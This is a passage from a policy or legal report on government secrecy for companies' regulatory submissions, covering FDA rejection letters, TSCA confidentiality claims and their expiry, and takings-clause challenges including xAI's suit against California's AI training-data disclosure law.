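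Ropes & Gray considered whether the FDA could publish rejection letters under the exception for a summary of data on "a specific pending issue". The firm thought that a general wish for transparency is probably not a specific pending issue, and that a whole letter is hard to describe as a summary of selected data. The exception also doesn't cover applications whose existence nobody has acknowledged.

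Those applications are the strongest part of the companies' case. Covington's lawyers counted 127 letters about unapproved applications in the FDA's database. For at least 36 of them, they found no earlier public disclosure of the application. If they are right, the FDA violated the plain text of its own regulation each time. Removing trade secrets would not have prevented this, because the company's name on the letter was enough to reveal that the application existed.

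The petition also argues that the FDA acted arbitrarily because it did not acknowledge or adequately explain its change of position, or consider how much companies had relied on the old one. This seems a serious objection, because companies filed these applications under a regulation that promised secrecy. In the terms of *Argus Leader*, they can say that they kept the information private and that the government assured them it would too. Companies that file now have less reason to expect secrecy, because they know the FDA may publish a rejection.

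The petition also warns that publishing a trade secret would be an unconstitutional taking of private property without compensation. Its evidence, however, concerns confidential commercial information, and it does not accuse the FDA of having released a trade secret so far. It says that the FDA left substantive deficiencies unredacted in almost half the letters, and that four of those letters contained highly sensitive clinical detail. Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters* names Lykos Therapeutics and Stealth BioTherapeutics among the companies whose letters the petition cites.

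Dickos and colleagues observe that a rejection letter may disclose a trial's main endpoint or statistical methods for the first time, showing competitors what the FDA will not accept. The petition calls this free-riding, and notes that the FDA presented the same effect as a benefit when it said the letters would help developers avoid mistakes. Both descriptions are accurate. A company that spent years finding out that an endpoint fails loses an advantage when its rivals can learn this from a letter, but patients benefit if those rivals don't enroll them in another trial that would fail.

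Some supporters of publication accept that current law does not clearly support them. CSPI (2026), a consumer group that wants the FDA to extend the practice to all its product centers, calls the legal basis "unclear" without a change in the regulations. It notes that the FDA itself used to think such a change was necessary. Because CSPI wants the agency to win, its doubts deserve more weight than those of the industry's lawyers. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) reports proposals from academics who also think the releases have shown their value and want the FDA to carry them out better.

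The planned rule would address the clearest violation. According to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, it would end the "longstanding presumption" that the mere existence of an application is confidential commercial information. Section 301(j) should not prevent this, because the fact that a company has applied is not a method or process. Clinical details would be harder to release, because section 1905 still covers any that really are confidential, and the FDA would have to show that Congress contemplated a rule releasing them. The kind of amendment Makary requested would settle that question. Congress could pass one when it renews the law on drug companies' user fees, which is due by the end of September 2027.

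### The deramiocel letter

Capricor's first rejection letter is a useful test of these arguments. The company applied on December 31, 2024, relying on HOPE-2, a randomized, placebo-controlled trial that had stopped enrolling patients early, and on interim results from an extension in which everyone knew they were receiving the treatment. The FDA sent its complete response letter on July 9, 2025. It later said in slides on the application's history that it had rejected the application because neither study provided evidence of effectiveness.

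The FDA posted the letter that September. Posting it did not reveal the application's existence, because Capricor had already announced both the filing and the rejection to investors, so the petition's best argument fails here. That leaves the rule that even an acknowledged application stays confidential until approval, apart from a summary for a specific pending issue.

On that point, Makary's distinction between the company's data and the agency's reasoning works fairly well. The FDA's reviewers reached the conclusion that HOPE-2 did not show effectiveness, and it is hard to see how a competitor could use that conclusion to copy deramiocel. Their reasons are harder to classify, because rivals would learn something about how Capricor designed and analyzed the trial from a full account of what was wrong with it.

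The redactions reflect less well on the FDA. Dickos and colleagues found that, across the September batch, the agency routinely blacked out manufacturing problems but left in most of the clinical and statistical criticism. This pattern roughly follows section 301(j), which emphasizes methods and processes. It fits 20.61 less well, because confidential commercial information can include clinical plans as well as factory procedures.

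In all 89 letters, the agency also redacted the name of the official who had signed, citing Exemption 4. An official's name is neither a trade secret nor a company's confidential commercial information, and the FDA had not ordinarily redacted such names from letters it released after approval. It may have had a good reason, such as protecting staff from harassment, but then it should have cited FOIA's exemption for personal privacy. Misapplying the trade secrets exemption to these names makes the FDA's other redactions harder to trust.

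Capricor complained mostly about fairness. The FDA had posted the letter without warning and had not published the detailed reply that Capricor sent soon after receiving the letter. According to TipRanks' *Capricor Therapeutics responds to FDA posting of dermiocel CRL*, the company then released the reply itself. This suggests that Capricor cared much more about winning an argument in front of its shareholders than about keeping competitors from reading about its trial.

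Advance notice would have addressed part of this complaint, and the FDA used to give something similar. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices* (2025) notes that the agency often consulted companies about proposed redactions to complicated records. If a journalist had requested Capricor's letter under FOIA, section 20.61 would have given the company a chance to object. Capricor had no such chance because the FDA posted the letter on its own initiative, and it is hard to defend giving a company less protection when nobody has requested the record.

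Notice has drawbacks, however. According to the petition, it would reduce the burden on FDA staff. Dickos and Butler doubt this, because officials would still have to propose the redactions and then argue about them. Notice would also give every rejected company time to bring a reverse-FOIA suit, and a few determined companies could greatly delay publication that is meant to be "prompt".

The FDA's criticism was harsher with the second deramiocel letter, in November 2026. Capricor announced that the FDA had found "clinical deficiencies" and insufficient evidence of effectiveness. In a separate statement, the agency accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" in its key study. Wu (2026) reported in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* that the alleged violations included breaches of the rules that keep participants and researchers from knowing who received the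 treatment, and changes to the statistical plan after the fact. If the accusation is right, families of boys with Duchenne have an obvious interest in knowing it.

No court has tested these arguments on a complete response letter, as far as the public record to late April 2026 shows, and Dickos and Butler had by then seen no lawsuit from the industry. The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that the FDA is right, because a company that gets no notice cannot easily sue before publication, and a reverse-FOIA suit afterwards comes too late. A company could still challenge the policy as a whole, but if it wanted to hide the existence of its application, it would have to find a way to keep it secret while suing in open court.

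## Chemicals: secrecy claims that must be justified and that expire

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires chemical companies to do more than drug companies to keep information confidential. Under the original 1976 Act, companies could claim almost anything as confidential and seldom had to explain why. Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, a company must usually justify a confidentiality claim when submitting it, the EPA must check many of the claims, and most claims that need justification expire after ten years unless the company renews them.

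### Forty years of unchecked claims

Under the old rules, a company could often claim confidentiality by ticking a box, and the EPA then had to protect the information until it successfully challenged the claim. Challenging a claim took much longer than making one, because staff had to ask the company for its reasons, review them, ask for consent to release, persuade the agency's lawyers to issue a denial, and then wait 30 days in case the company sued.

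The EPA hired Hampshire Research Associates to study the effects and gave the firm access to internal records from 1979 to 1990. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) summarizes the firm's 1992 report. Denison worked for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an environmental group that wanted fewer secrets. Companies had claimed confidentiality in more than 90 percent of their notices about new chemicals and for more than a fifth of health and safety studies. They also claimed it in more than a quarter of the notices that warned the EPA of a substantial risk. Four-fifths of those claims covered the chemical's identity, so the public could learn that a chemical was dangerous without learning which one.

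Until 1982, the EPA required companies to justify confidentiality claims about new chemicals when they made them, and about 70 percent of notices from the program's first four years concealed the chemical's identity. The EPA then dropped the requirement, and by 1990 the share had risen to 92 percent. Companies may have had other reasons to become more secretive, but the timing suggests that they claim confidentiality more often when they don't have to justify it up front.

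In 1990 the EPA challenged every confidentiality claim in a batch of health and safety submissions, and each company withdrew or narrowed its claim. One company had concealed its own name and the chemical's because the health effect in its study was "highly unusual" and it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern." This reason concerned public relations and had nothing to do with competitors.

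The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found much the same pattern in 2005. About 95 percent of new-chemical notices contained at least one confidentiality claim. The EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those it challenged.

GAO pointed out that the EPA had no data on how many claims were unjustified. The claims that the EPA picked don't show that nearly all were baseless, because it picked ones it already suspected, mostly about health and safety studies, which the Act had never meant to keep secret. A company might also drop a valid claim because it was not worth arguing about.

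Denison compares TSCA with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of chemicals that factories release. In 1988, companies made only 23 trade secret claims on more than 70,000 inventory forms. The program required companies to justify claims when making them and to provide a senior official's certification, and it penalized false claims. But it also allowed claims for only a few kinds of information, so these checks probably do not explain the whole difference from TSCA.

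The EPA also generally could not share confidential TSCA data with states or foreign governments. Illinois regulators saw some of it in a study that chemical companies and the EPA cooperated with, and found toxicity data that would help emergency planners. They also found companies that seemed to have given the EPA information they had failed to report to the state.

GAO recommended that companies be required to reassert their confidentiality claims after a set period, and that Congress let the EPA share data with states and foreign governments. Industry representatives did not object in principle to renewing claims if the period was long enough, such as five years or more. According to the EPA's *TSCA Confidential Business Information*, the agency announced in 2010 that it would deny most confidentiality claims for the identity of chemicals in health and safety studies, and began reviewing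 more than 16,000 secret chemical identities.

### Making a claim under the 2016 rules

In June 2016, the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act rewrote section 14 of TSCA, which is codified at 15 U.S.C. § 2613.

A company must now make its claim when it submits the information. It must state that it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information confidential and that no other federal law requires disclosure. It must also have a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and to believe that nobody could readily discover the information by reverse engineering. An authorized official certifies that all this is true.

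The requirement of substantial harm is much like the one the Supreme Court removed from Exemption 4 three years later, in *Argus Leader*. Because Congress wrote this requirement into section 14, a chemical company still cannot rely only on keeping the information private.

A company must then substantiate its claim that the information is confidential. For example, the EPA asks companies that file substantial-risk notices whether the information appears in advertisements, safety data sheets or patents, who outside the company has seen it, and exactly how its release would cause harm.

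Several kinds of information are exempt from substantiation:

- details of how a company makes or processes a chemical
- sales and marketing information
- the names of customers and suppliers
- the full composition of a mixture
- specific uses of a chemical
- specific production and import volumes
- the identity of a new chemical before it goes on sale

These exemptions cover much of what a competitor would most like to know. They make some sense, because this kind of information usually is secret and checking every claim would waste the EPA's time. But they also let a company overclaim in these categories with little risk of being noticed. The exemptions no longer apply if somebody requests the information under FOIA, if the EPA has reason to doubt the claim, or if it finds that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *EPA review of confidentiality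 claims under TSCA section 14(f)*, a company that has never substantiated its claim gives it up if it ignores the EPA's request to do so.

A company that claims a chemical's identity as a secret must supply a generic name for public use. The name must describe the chemical's structure as specifically as practicable, leaving out only the features the company needs to hide. Once the EPA approves the claim, it also gives the chemical a unique identifier, which it attaches to all public information about that chemical. A researcher can then tell that two toxicity studies concern the same substance without knowing which substance it is. An AI regulator could use a similar system to publish several findings about one unreleased model.

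The EPA must review every claim that keeps secret the identity of a chemical already on sale, and at least 25 percent of the other claims that companies must substantiate. It has 90 days to review a claim, and if it misses the deadline, the claim stands.

If the EPA denies a company's confidentiality claim, it gives the company written reasons and normally 30 days' notice before releasing the information. The company can sue in federal district court during that time, and the EPA must usually wait for the ruling. Section 14 gives the company the right to sue directly, so it does not have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act as Chrysler did.

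### What a company cannot keep secret

Section 14 does not protect health and safety studies of chemicals that are on sale, or of chemicals for which TSCA requires testing or advance notice. The EPA may not use FOIA's Exemption 4 to withhold such a study.

The EPA still has to remove anything that would reveal how a company makes or processes the chemical, or the proportions of a mixture. Suppose a study found that a solvent damaged rats' livers, and also described the manufacturing step that left an impurity in the solvent. The EPA could publish the liver finding but not the description of the step.

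The definition of "health and safety study" determines how much of a study this leaves open. EDF challenged the EPA's 2023 confidentiality rule partly by arguing that it defined the term too narrowly. According to the D.C. Circuit (2024), EDF wanted a definition that covered the entire document. The court denied EDF's petition and granted one from industry groups, as Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Confidentiality Protections Upheld by D.C. Circuit Court* reports. The industry groups objected that companies reporting a chemical by code number, without knowing its identity, had to claim confidentiality for that identity or it would lose its protection. The court held this requirement unlawful.

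Section 14 also lets the EPA publish general descriptions of how companies make and use a chemical, and production volumes given as a range or as a combined figure for several companies. If the EPA bans or phases out a chemical, it must presume that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the company's interest in secrecy. The company can try to rebut that presumption.

The EPA must disclose confidential information if it determines that this is necessary to protect health or the environment against an unreasonable risk. It may not weigh the cost to the company. The company gets 15 days' notice, or none if the harm is imminent and substantial. An EPA official who wants to warn the public about such a risk therefore has express authority to do so, which section 1905 does not provide.

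### Who else may see the secrets

The 2016 amendments also require the EPA to share confidential information with certain outsiders who need it, but the recipients may not publish what they learn.

| Who may see it | When | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| State, local and tribal governments | They need it to administer or enforce a law, and ask in writing | An agreement with the EPA, and safeguards comparable to the EPA's own |
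| Doctors and nurses treating a patient; health and environmental professionals in government | They have reason to suspect an exposure or release, and that the information would help | A written statement of need and a signed confidentiality agreement |
| Emergency responders, including medical staff, poison centers, police and firefighters | They have reason to suspect an emergency, and that the information would help | Immediate access; if the company asks, the paperwork can follow |
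| Federal contractors | The EPA thinks they need it for their work under TSCA | Whatever conditions the EPA sets |

The EPA must give the company 15 days' notice before it shares information with a state or, outside an emergency, with a doctor. In an emergency, it notifies the company afterwards. It does not have to notify the company when it shares information with contractors. A company can sue to stop the EPA from sharing information with a state, but the EPA does not have to wait for the court's decision.

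Other federal employees may see the information if they need it for their duties under health or environmental laws, or for a specific law enforcement purpose. Congressional committees can also demand it. Congress did not extend access to foreign governments, although GAO had recommended it. Independent scientists, such as university toxicologists, also have no right to see a secret formula, however useful their research might be, unless they are treating a patient or working for the government. An AI law with the same access rules would exclude most academic researchers unless the regulator hired them.

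### A separate crime for leaks

Someone who leaks information that section 14 protects faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The prosecution must prove that the person obtained the information under section 14, knew it was protected, and willfully disclosed it to somebody not entitled to it. Doctors and emergency responders may tell a patient whatever is needed for diagnosis or treatment.

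This crime replaces the one in 18 U.S.C. 1905, which does not apply to information that the EPA obtains under TSCA. The TSCA crime is milder in some ways, because it requires willfulness and a convicted official does not automatically lose the job. But it applies to any individual who gets access under section 14, including contractors, state officials and doctors, whom section 1905 mostly does not cover. It also appears to cover people who have since left their jobs, because it refers to anyone who "obtained possession of" the information.

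The substitute also gives officials less reason to be overcautious. Section 1905 covers almost any business data, but under section 14 an EPA employee commits a crime only by disclosing information the section protects. Releasing the results of a health and safety study is therefore not normally a crime under either provision.

Companies face less risk, because Section 14 sets no penalty of its own for an unjustified claim. A false certification could arguably violate TSCA and lead to a civil fine, but in most cases a company that overclaims will at worst lose the claim.

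### The first claims expire

Claims that need substantiation last for ten years, and a company can renew them any number of times. Claims in the exempt categories have no expiry date. The ten-year limit also does not apply to claims made before the 2016 amendments, although the EPA can make companies justify some of those again.

The first claims were due to expire on June 22, 2026. In January the EPA (2026) announced that it would notify companies through its electronic reporting system and publish lists of expiring claims. It also promised not to release anything until companies had a chance to request extensions.

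The EPA published its first list of confidential business information (CBI) claims due to expire in late April. It had 294 entries, for claims expiring by August 1, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026). The claims came from many kinds of submission, including notices about new chemicals, reports of substantial risks, and export notifications. The list left out claims to chemical identities, whose expiry dates the EPA publishes separately (Anderson, 2026). The EPA expected expirations to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe.

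In a hypothetical case, a company tells the EPA on July 11, 2016, that it plans to make a new paint additive, and attaches a skin irritation test. It asks the agency to keep secret the company's name, the additive's identity, the manufacturing process and the planned production volume.

The company does not have to give reasons for keeping the process and the volume secret, and these claims never expire. It has to substantiate its claim to keep its own name secret, and that claim will expire on July 11, 2026. It cannot keep the test results secret. It does not have to give reasons for keeping the additive's identity secret until March 2017, when it starts selling the additive. It then files a substantiated claim with a generic name. The EPA approves this claim, which will expire in March 2027.

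The EPA must warn the company by May 12, 2026, that the confidentiality claim for its name is about to expire. The company has until June 11 to request an extension. It enters the case number in an online form and chooses how to justify the claim. It can write a new substantiation, refer the agency to one from another filing, or rely on what it wrote in 2016, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). An official certifies the request, and the company cannot amend it afterwards.

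The EPA should decide by July 11. If it agrees, the name stays secret for another ten years. If it refuses, it gives the company its reasons, and the company can go to court. If the company never asks, the EPA may publish the name without further notice. If the EPA is late with its warning or its decision, it keeps the name confidential until it has completed the overdue step.

The option to reuse the original substantiation seems a weakness. Section 14 requires a company to substantiate "the need to extend" protection, and reasons from 2016 can hardly show what would harm it in 2026. By then the company might have advertised itself as the maker. The option is not available for chemical identities, so the company in the example would need a new substantiation in 2027.

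All companies that claim the same chemical identity as confidential share one expiry date, generally set by the first approved claim after the 2016 amendments (Arnold & Porter, 2026). If a second company had started making the paint additive in 2020 and claimed its identity as confidential, that claim would also expire in March 2027, after about seven years.

Steptoe reports that, before the process began, companies worried about out-of-date contact details, staff who had left, and the burden of tracking so many claims. Some wanted to renew all their claims about a chemical together instead of submission by submission. These are real difficulties for a company that has merged or reorganized since 2016, although a company that has forgotten about a secret may not need it protected.

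The EPA does not appear to have published how many companies requested extensions or how many requests it granted, so it is too early to tell whether expiry removes many unnecessary claims or mostly produces paperwork. Either way, ten years would be too long for most AI secrets, because few competitors in 2026 would be interested in how a developer trained a model in 2016.

The main litigation in the months before the first expiry date was about disclosure within a lawsuit rather than to the public. In a case EDF brought in 2020, a federal court ordered the EPA to produce about 84 complete, unredacted notices about new chemicals by March 23, 2026, under a protective order that limited their use. Arkema, a chemical company that had filed one of the notices, sued the EPA ten days before the deadline to stop it from handing over Arkema's secrets. The EPA missed the deadline and asked the court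 to suspend the order.

Arkema argued that the order was too broad, the protective order was too weak, and section 14 did not authorize the disclosure. The last argument looks hard to sustain, because under section 14 the EPA "shall" disclose confidential information when a court order requires it. The objection to the protective order is more plausible, since a company has good reason to care who reads an unredacted file. Both cases were still pending when Steptoe described them in the spring of 2026.

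### Whether the EPA can keep up

The EPA has rejected a substantial share of the claims it has reviewed. The figures below come from the EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* and two earlier versions of that page. Each row covers cases the agency had received since June 22, 2016, and a case can contain several claims.

| Up to | All claims approved | All claims denied | Some approved, some denied | Total decided |
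|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 15, 2020 | 882 | 602 | 97 | 1,581 |
| October 1, 2024 | 6,333 | 2,846 | 1,050 | 10,229 |
| April 1, 2025 | 6,483 | 3,042 | 1,168 | 10,693 |

By April 2025 the EPA had denied at least one claim in 39 percent of the cases it had decided. This is better evidence of overclaiming than the old audits, because the EPA did not choose only cases that looked suspicious. The rate is also fairly high, given that a company official must certify each claim. But the EPA may deny a claim because the company filled in the forms badly, so a denial doesn't prove that the information was harmless to release. The figure is also weak evidence about the exempt categories, which the EPA does not routinely check.

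The agency took some time to start refusing claims. By late June 2019 it had approved all the claims in 523 cases and denied all of them in only five, according to figures in the National Law Review. A year later the EPA had denied all the claims in 602 cases. (Comparisons between 2020 and later years are less reliable, because in 2021 the EPA began counting some submissions about several chemicals as several cases.)

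Review is slower than Congress intended when it set a 90-day deadline. From October 2024 to April 2025, 1,948 new cases arrived. The EPA decided 464 cases and closed another 973 without a decision, mostly because the claims turned out to be exempt from review. The backlog grew by about 500 cases, to roughly 7,500. At that rate, the EPA would need more than two and a half years to clear it even if no new cases arrived.

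(The EPA's own table puts the number of cases under review in April 2025 at 17,364. This must be a mistake, because it does not fit the other totals in the table, and the EPA had reported 7,121 six months earlier.)

The period may have been unusually busy. The EPA attributed an earlier rise in the backlog, in the summer of 2024, largely to the reports on chemical production that companies file every few years. But the agency has also struggled with a separate review of the secret identities of chemicals in current use. It extended the deadline for that review from February 2024 to February 2026. In 2024, it sent out only 254 of 520 final decisions because of faults in its computer systems.

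The EPA does not seem to have published an estimate of what this work costs. GAO called the old system of challenging claims "resource-intensive" when the EPA was challenging about 14 a year, and the agency now decides hundreds. It must also review every extension request, not just a sample, and has 30 days for each. The agency's power to charge companies fees under TSCA was due to end in June 2026 unless Congress extended it, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026* (2026).

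Companies have little reason to mind the delays, since their information stays confidential while they wait. The delays hurt people who want to know what is in a chemical and might be entitled to find out. If Congress gave an AI regulator the same duties without enough staff, developers could keep information secret for years under unjustified claims because nobody had reviewed them.

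## The case that companies are owed secrecy

Companies argue that the Constitution entitles them to much of the secrecy that Congress has granted by statute. Their argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, an act lawyers call a taking. If they are right, Congress could not repeal the Trade Secrets Act and let the FDA and EPA publish their files, at least not without compensating the companies.

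Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes this argument forcefully against a California disclosure law in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Its lawyers start from the idea that a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out. Publishing the secret ends that right and leaves the owner with no property in it, whereas a landowner still has the land after strangers have walked across it.

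The second argument, made by xAI, is that companies are unlikely to pay for years of research if the state then gives the results to their rivals, who understand them far better than consumers do. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains why this worries AI developers in particular. A mathematical process produces a model's weights, so they lack the human author that copyright requires, and many improvements in training are too abstract or too diffuse to patent. Trade secrecy is often the only legal protection developers have, and unlike a patent, it ends when the information is published.

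The third argument is that the government should keep its word. A company that handed over a study because officials promised to keep it confidential cannot take the study back if Congress later withdraws that protection. This argument requires the least theory, because even someone who doubts that information should count as property can see why breaking the promise is wrong. It has also been the most successful of the arguments in the Supreme Court.

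### Monsanto's pesticide data

Before a company can sell a pesticide in the United States, it must register the product with the EPA and submit studies of its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such data, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (Blackmun, 1984). If the EPA relied on Monsanto's studies to approve a similar product, the later applicant could avoid much of that expense without even reading them.

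Pesticide makers had repeatedly challenged the law that allowed this, as *Data Use and Compensation Under FIFRA* (Safir and Reagan, 1984) explained while the case was pending. Monsanto also objected to provisions that let the EPA show the company's safety data to the public. The drug company Abbott Laboratories and the American Chemical Society were among those who filed briefs supporting Monsanto.

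The Court agreed with Monsanto that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken them depended mostly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each study. Those expectations varied with the submission date because Congress had changed the pesticide law in 1972 and again in 1978.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What pesticide law said at the time | Could publishing the data, or using them for a rival, be a taking? |
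|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA could not publish data that the company had marked as trade secrets, or use them for another applicant without permission | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | The EPA could publish safety data, and could use them for other applicants on set terms | No |

For the earliest data, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act. The Court replied that the Act punishes officials who disclose information without authority, but does not guarantee companies that disclosure will never be authorized. It added that pesticides had long worried the public, so Monsanto should have realized that Congress might one day decide to publish the data. O'Connor (1984), in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company*, disagreed. She thought a company could reasonably expect officials not to commit what was then a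 crime, and would have treated publication of the early data as a taking too.

The majority's answer matters well beyond pesticides, because some information submitted to regulators is protected only by section 1905, an old criminal law. If Congress authorizes officials to release such information, the company that submitted it will find it hard to argue that section 1905 amounted to a promise of secrecy.

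From 1972 to 1978, companies could mark data they submitted to the EPA as trade secrets, and Congress promised that the agency would neither publish that data nor use it to assess a competitor's application. Monsanto invested and submitted data on those terms, and the government could not break that promise without compensating the company.

After 1978, Monsanto knew that the EPA might publish its safety data. Monsanto could submit the data and get a registration, or keep them secret and sell the pesticide abroad. The Court said that a voluntary submission in exchange for the advantages of registration "can hardly be called a taking", provided the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

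The Court called Monsanto's data property but protected them only where Monsanto had relied on a promise. That is unusual for property. A homeowner would keep the right to compensation even if the government had announced, before the purchase, that it takes houses without paying.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto did not get the order it had sought to stop the EPA. The Court struck down no part of the law, though Hattingh describes it as having done so. It held that Monsanto must first seek payment under the law's own arbitration scheme and could then sue the federal government for any shortfall. In a separate case brought by other pesticide makers, the Supreme Court told a trial court to reconsider its ruling in light of *Monsanto*. According to a Department of Justice brief, that court again declared a key provision unconstitutional. The central issue was how little power the law gave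 judges to review the arbitrators' awards. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in an opinion by O'Connor (1985).

### Charging rivals for a study that anyone can read

Monsanto's lawyers had treated public disclosure of safety studies and competitors' use of them as one injury, but the 1978 amendments dealt with them separately. The public may read a pesticide's safety studies, except for information about manufacturing processes and some ingredients. A competitor who wants the EPA to rely on those studies must wait, pay, or do both.

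Suppose a company submitted a rat study in 1980 and registered a weedkiller with a new active ingredient the same year. Until 1990, ten years after registration, no other applicant could rely on the study without the company's permission. From then until 1995, 15 years after the study was submitted, an applicant could rely on it by offering the company compensation, and an arbitrator would set the amount if they could not agree. After 1995 anyone could rely on it without paying.

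This arrangement protects the company only in the United States. A rival could use the published study to register a copy of the pesticide in another country. Congress therefore barred the EPA from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies, or to people acting for them, without the original company's consent. Anyone else, such as an American toxicologist, can get the data by affirming that they are not requesting it for such a company.

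The scheme deals well with the copying argument for safety studies, because most of their commercial value lies in getting a product approved, and the government controls approvals. It would not work for a formula or a training method, which a rival can use without applying to an agency. An AI regulator that licensed models could borrow the scheme for expensive safety tests and make a second developer share the cost if it relied on the first developer's results. This requires licensing, because the second developer would be paying to use those results in its license application.

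### Cigarettes, raisins and drug prices

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand, and let the state publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, so on a strict reading of *Monsanto* they should have lost their challenge to the law.

The tobacco companies won in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), before the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England. The court found that they could reasonably expect secrecy because the country's legal tradition had long let them keep their recipes to themselves, as Hattingh recounts. This had some basis in federal law, which already required the companies to report their additives to the health department, but without naming the brands, and forbade officials to reveal the list.

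*Reilly* is the companies' best precedent, but it is a weak one. Musser notes that it is the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets, and that the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publication is automatically a taking because it destroys the trade secret completely. The other thought that this automatic rule applied only to land, and used the ordinary test from *Penn Central* (1978), under which judges weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

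The Supreme Court returned to *Monsanto* in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To keep prices up, the department required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, in some years without payment. It defended this partly by citing *Monsanto*, arguing that the growers had chosen to sell raisins and knew the conditions. Chief Justice Roberts rejected the comparison, writing that selling ordinary produce is not a "special governmental benefit" that the government can exchange for constitutional rights. He read *Monsanto* as a case in which a company disclosed the hazards of a dangerous product in return for a license to sell it, and he did not consider raisins dangerous.

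*Horne* limits what a legislature can achieve by giving notice, so a legislature probably cannot simply announce that anyone who sells a product must give up their secrets. For AI, much may depend on whether judges think a model is more like a pesticide or a raisin. A frontier model that could help somebody make a weapon seems closer to the pesticide, especially if the state wants to publish information about that danger, while a program that designs birthday cards seems closer to the raisin.

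Drug companies are now asking the Supreme Court to decide how broadly *Horne* applies. An Oregon law makes them report costs and revenues for certain drugs and explain their price increases, and it lets the state publish even trade secrets when the public interest requires it. A federal district court held that every such publication would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling, over a partial dissent, in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025).

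According to the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) filed by PhRMA, the industry's trade association, the Ninth Circuit held that drug makers cannot reasonably expect secrecy because they choose to work in a "highly regulated" industry. The petition objects that banks, hospitals and energy companies would lose their property on the same reasoning. That is a fair criticism, since heavy regulation of one matter does not warn a company that it will have to disclose information about another. But the case is a poor test of the court's reasoning. The takings-law blog inversecondemnation points out that Oregon has not disclosed any trade secrets, and that the association challenged the law as a whole. A company whose own secret was about to appear on a state website would have a better claim.

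xAI filed a brief in the case in March 2026, according to the docket in the Supreme Court's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026). The justices then asked the federal government whether they should hear it, as Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports.

### xAI against California

The California law that xAI is fighting, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they train on, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 and, unlike many disclosure laws, makes no exception for trade secrets.

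xAI sued three days before it took effect. The company says that its choice of sources is a large part of what makes its models competitive, and that even the size of a dataset would show rivals what they lack. It restricts the information to employees who need it and makes them sign confidentiality agreements. It also argues that the public gains little in return, because consumers judge a model by how well it works. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from an advocacy group that supports the law, replies that removing certain material from the training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether developers have done it.

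On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the takings claim was too abstract. xAI had to show that the particular information the law would make it post was a trade secret. As Loring (2026) stresses, the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional.

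*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) uses an example to show xAI's difficulty. A developer with a clever secret method for filtering data can say that it filters its data without revealing the method. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries, which *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes as general, OpenAI's especially so. xAI has posted one too, and says that it reveals no trade secrets but that California might find it insufficient and demand more. xAI has lost nothing if the state accepts the summary, and will have a much more concrete case if the state rejects it and insists on a list of sources.

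xAI is on firmer ground about the past. It began developing its datasets in early 2023, and nobody introduced the bill until January 2024. A company can't decide to stay out of the California market in 2023 because of a law passed in 2024, so the argument that it accepted the conditions doesn't work for that period. Both Hattingh and Sokhansanj concede that retroactivity strengthens the claim. The information at stake is also the oldest, however, and in this industry probably the least valuable, unless xAI still uses the same sources.

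According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled by November 28. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The district court case is on hold, and developers must still post their summaries. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a win for xAI might not settle whether the law takes its property. xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and the court could decide the appeal mainly on that ground.

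### Whether a right to redact becomes a promise

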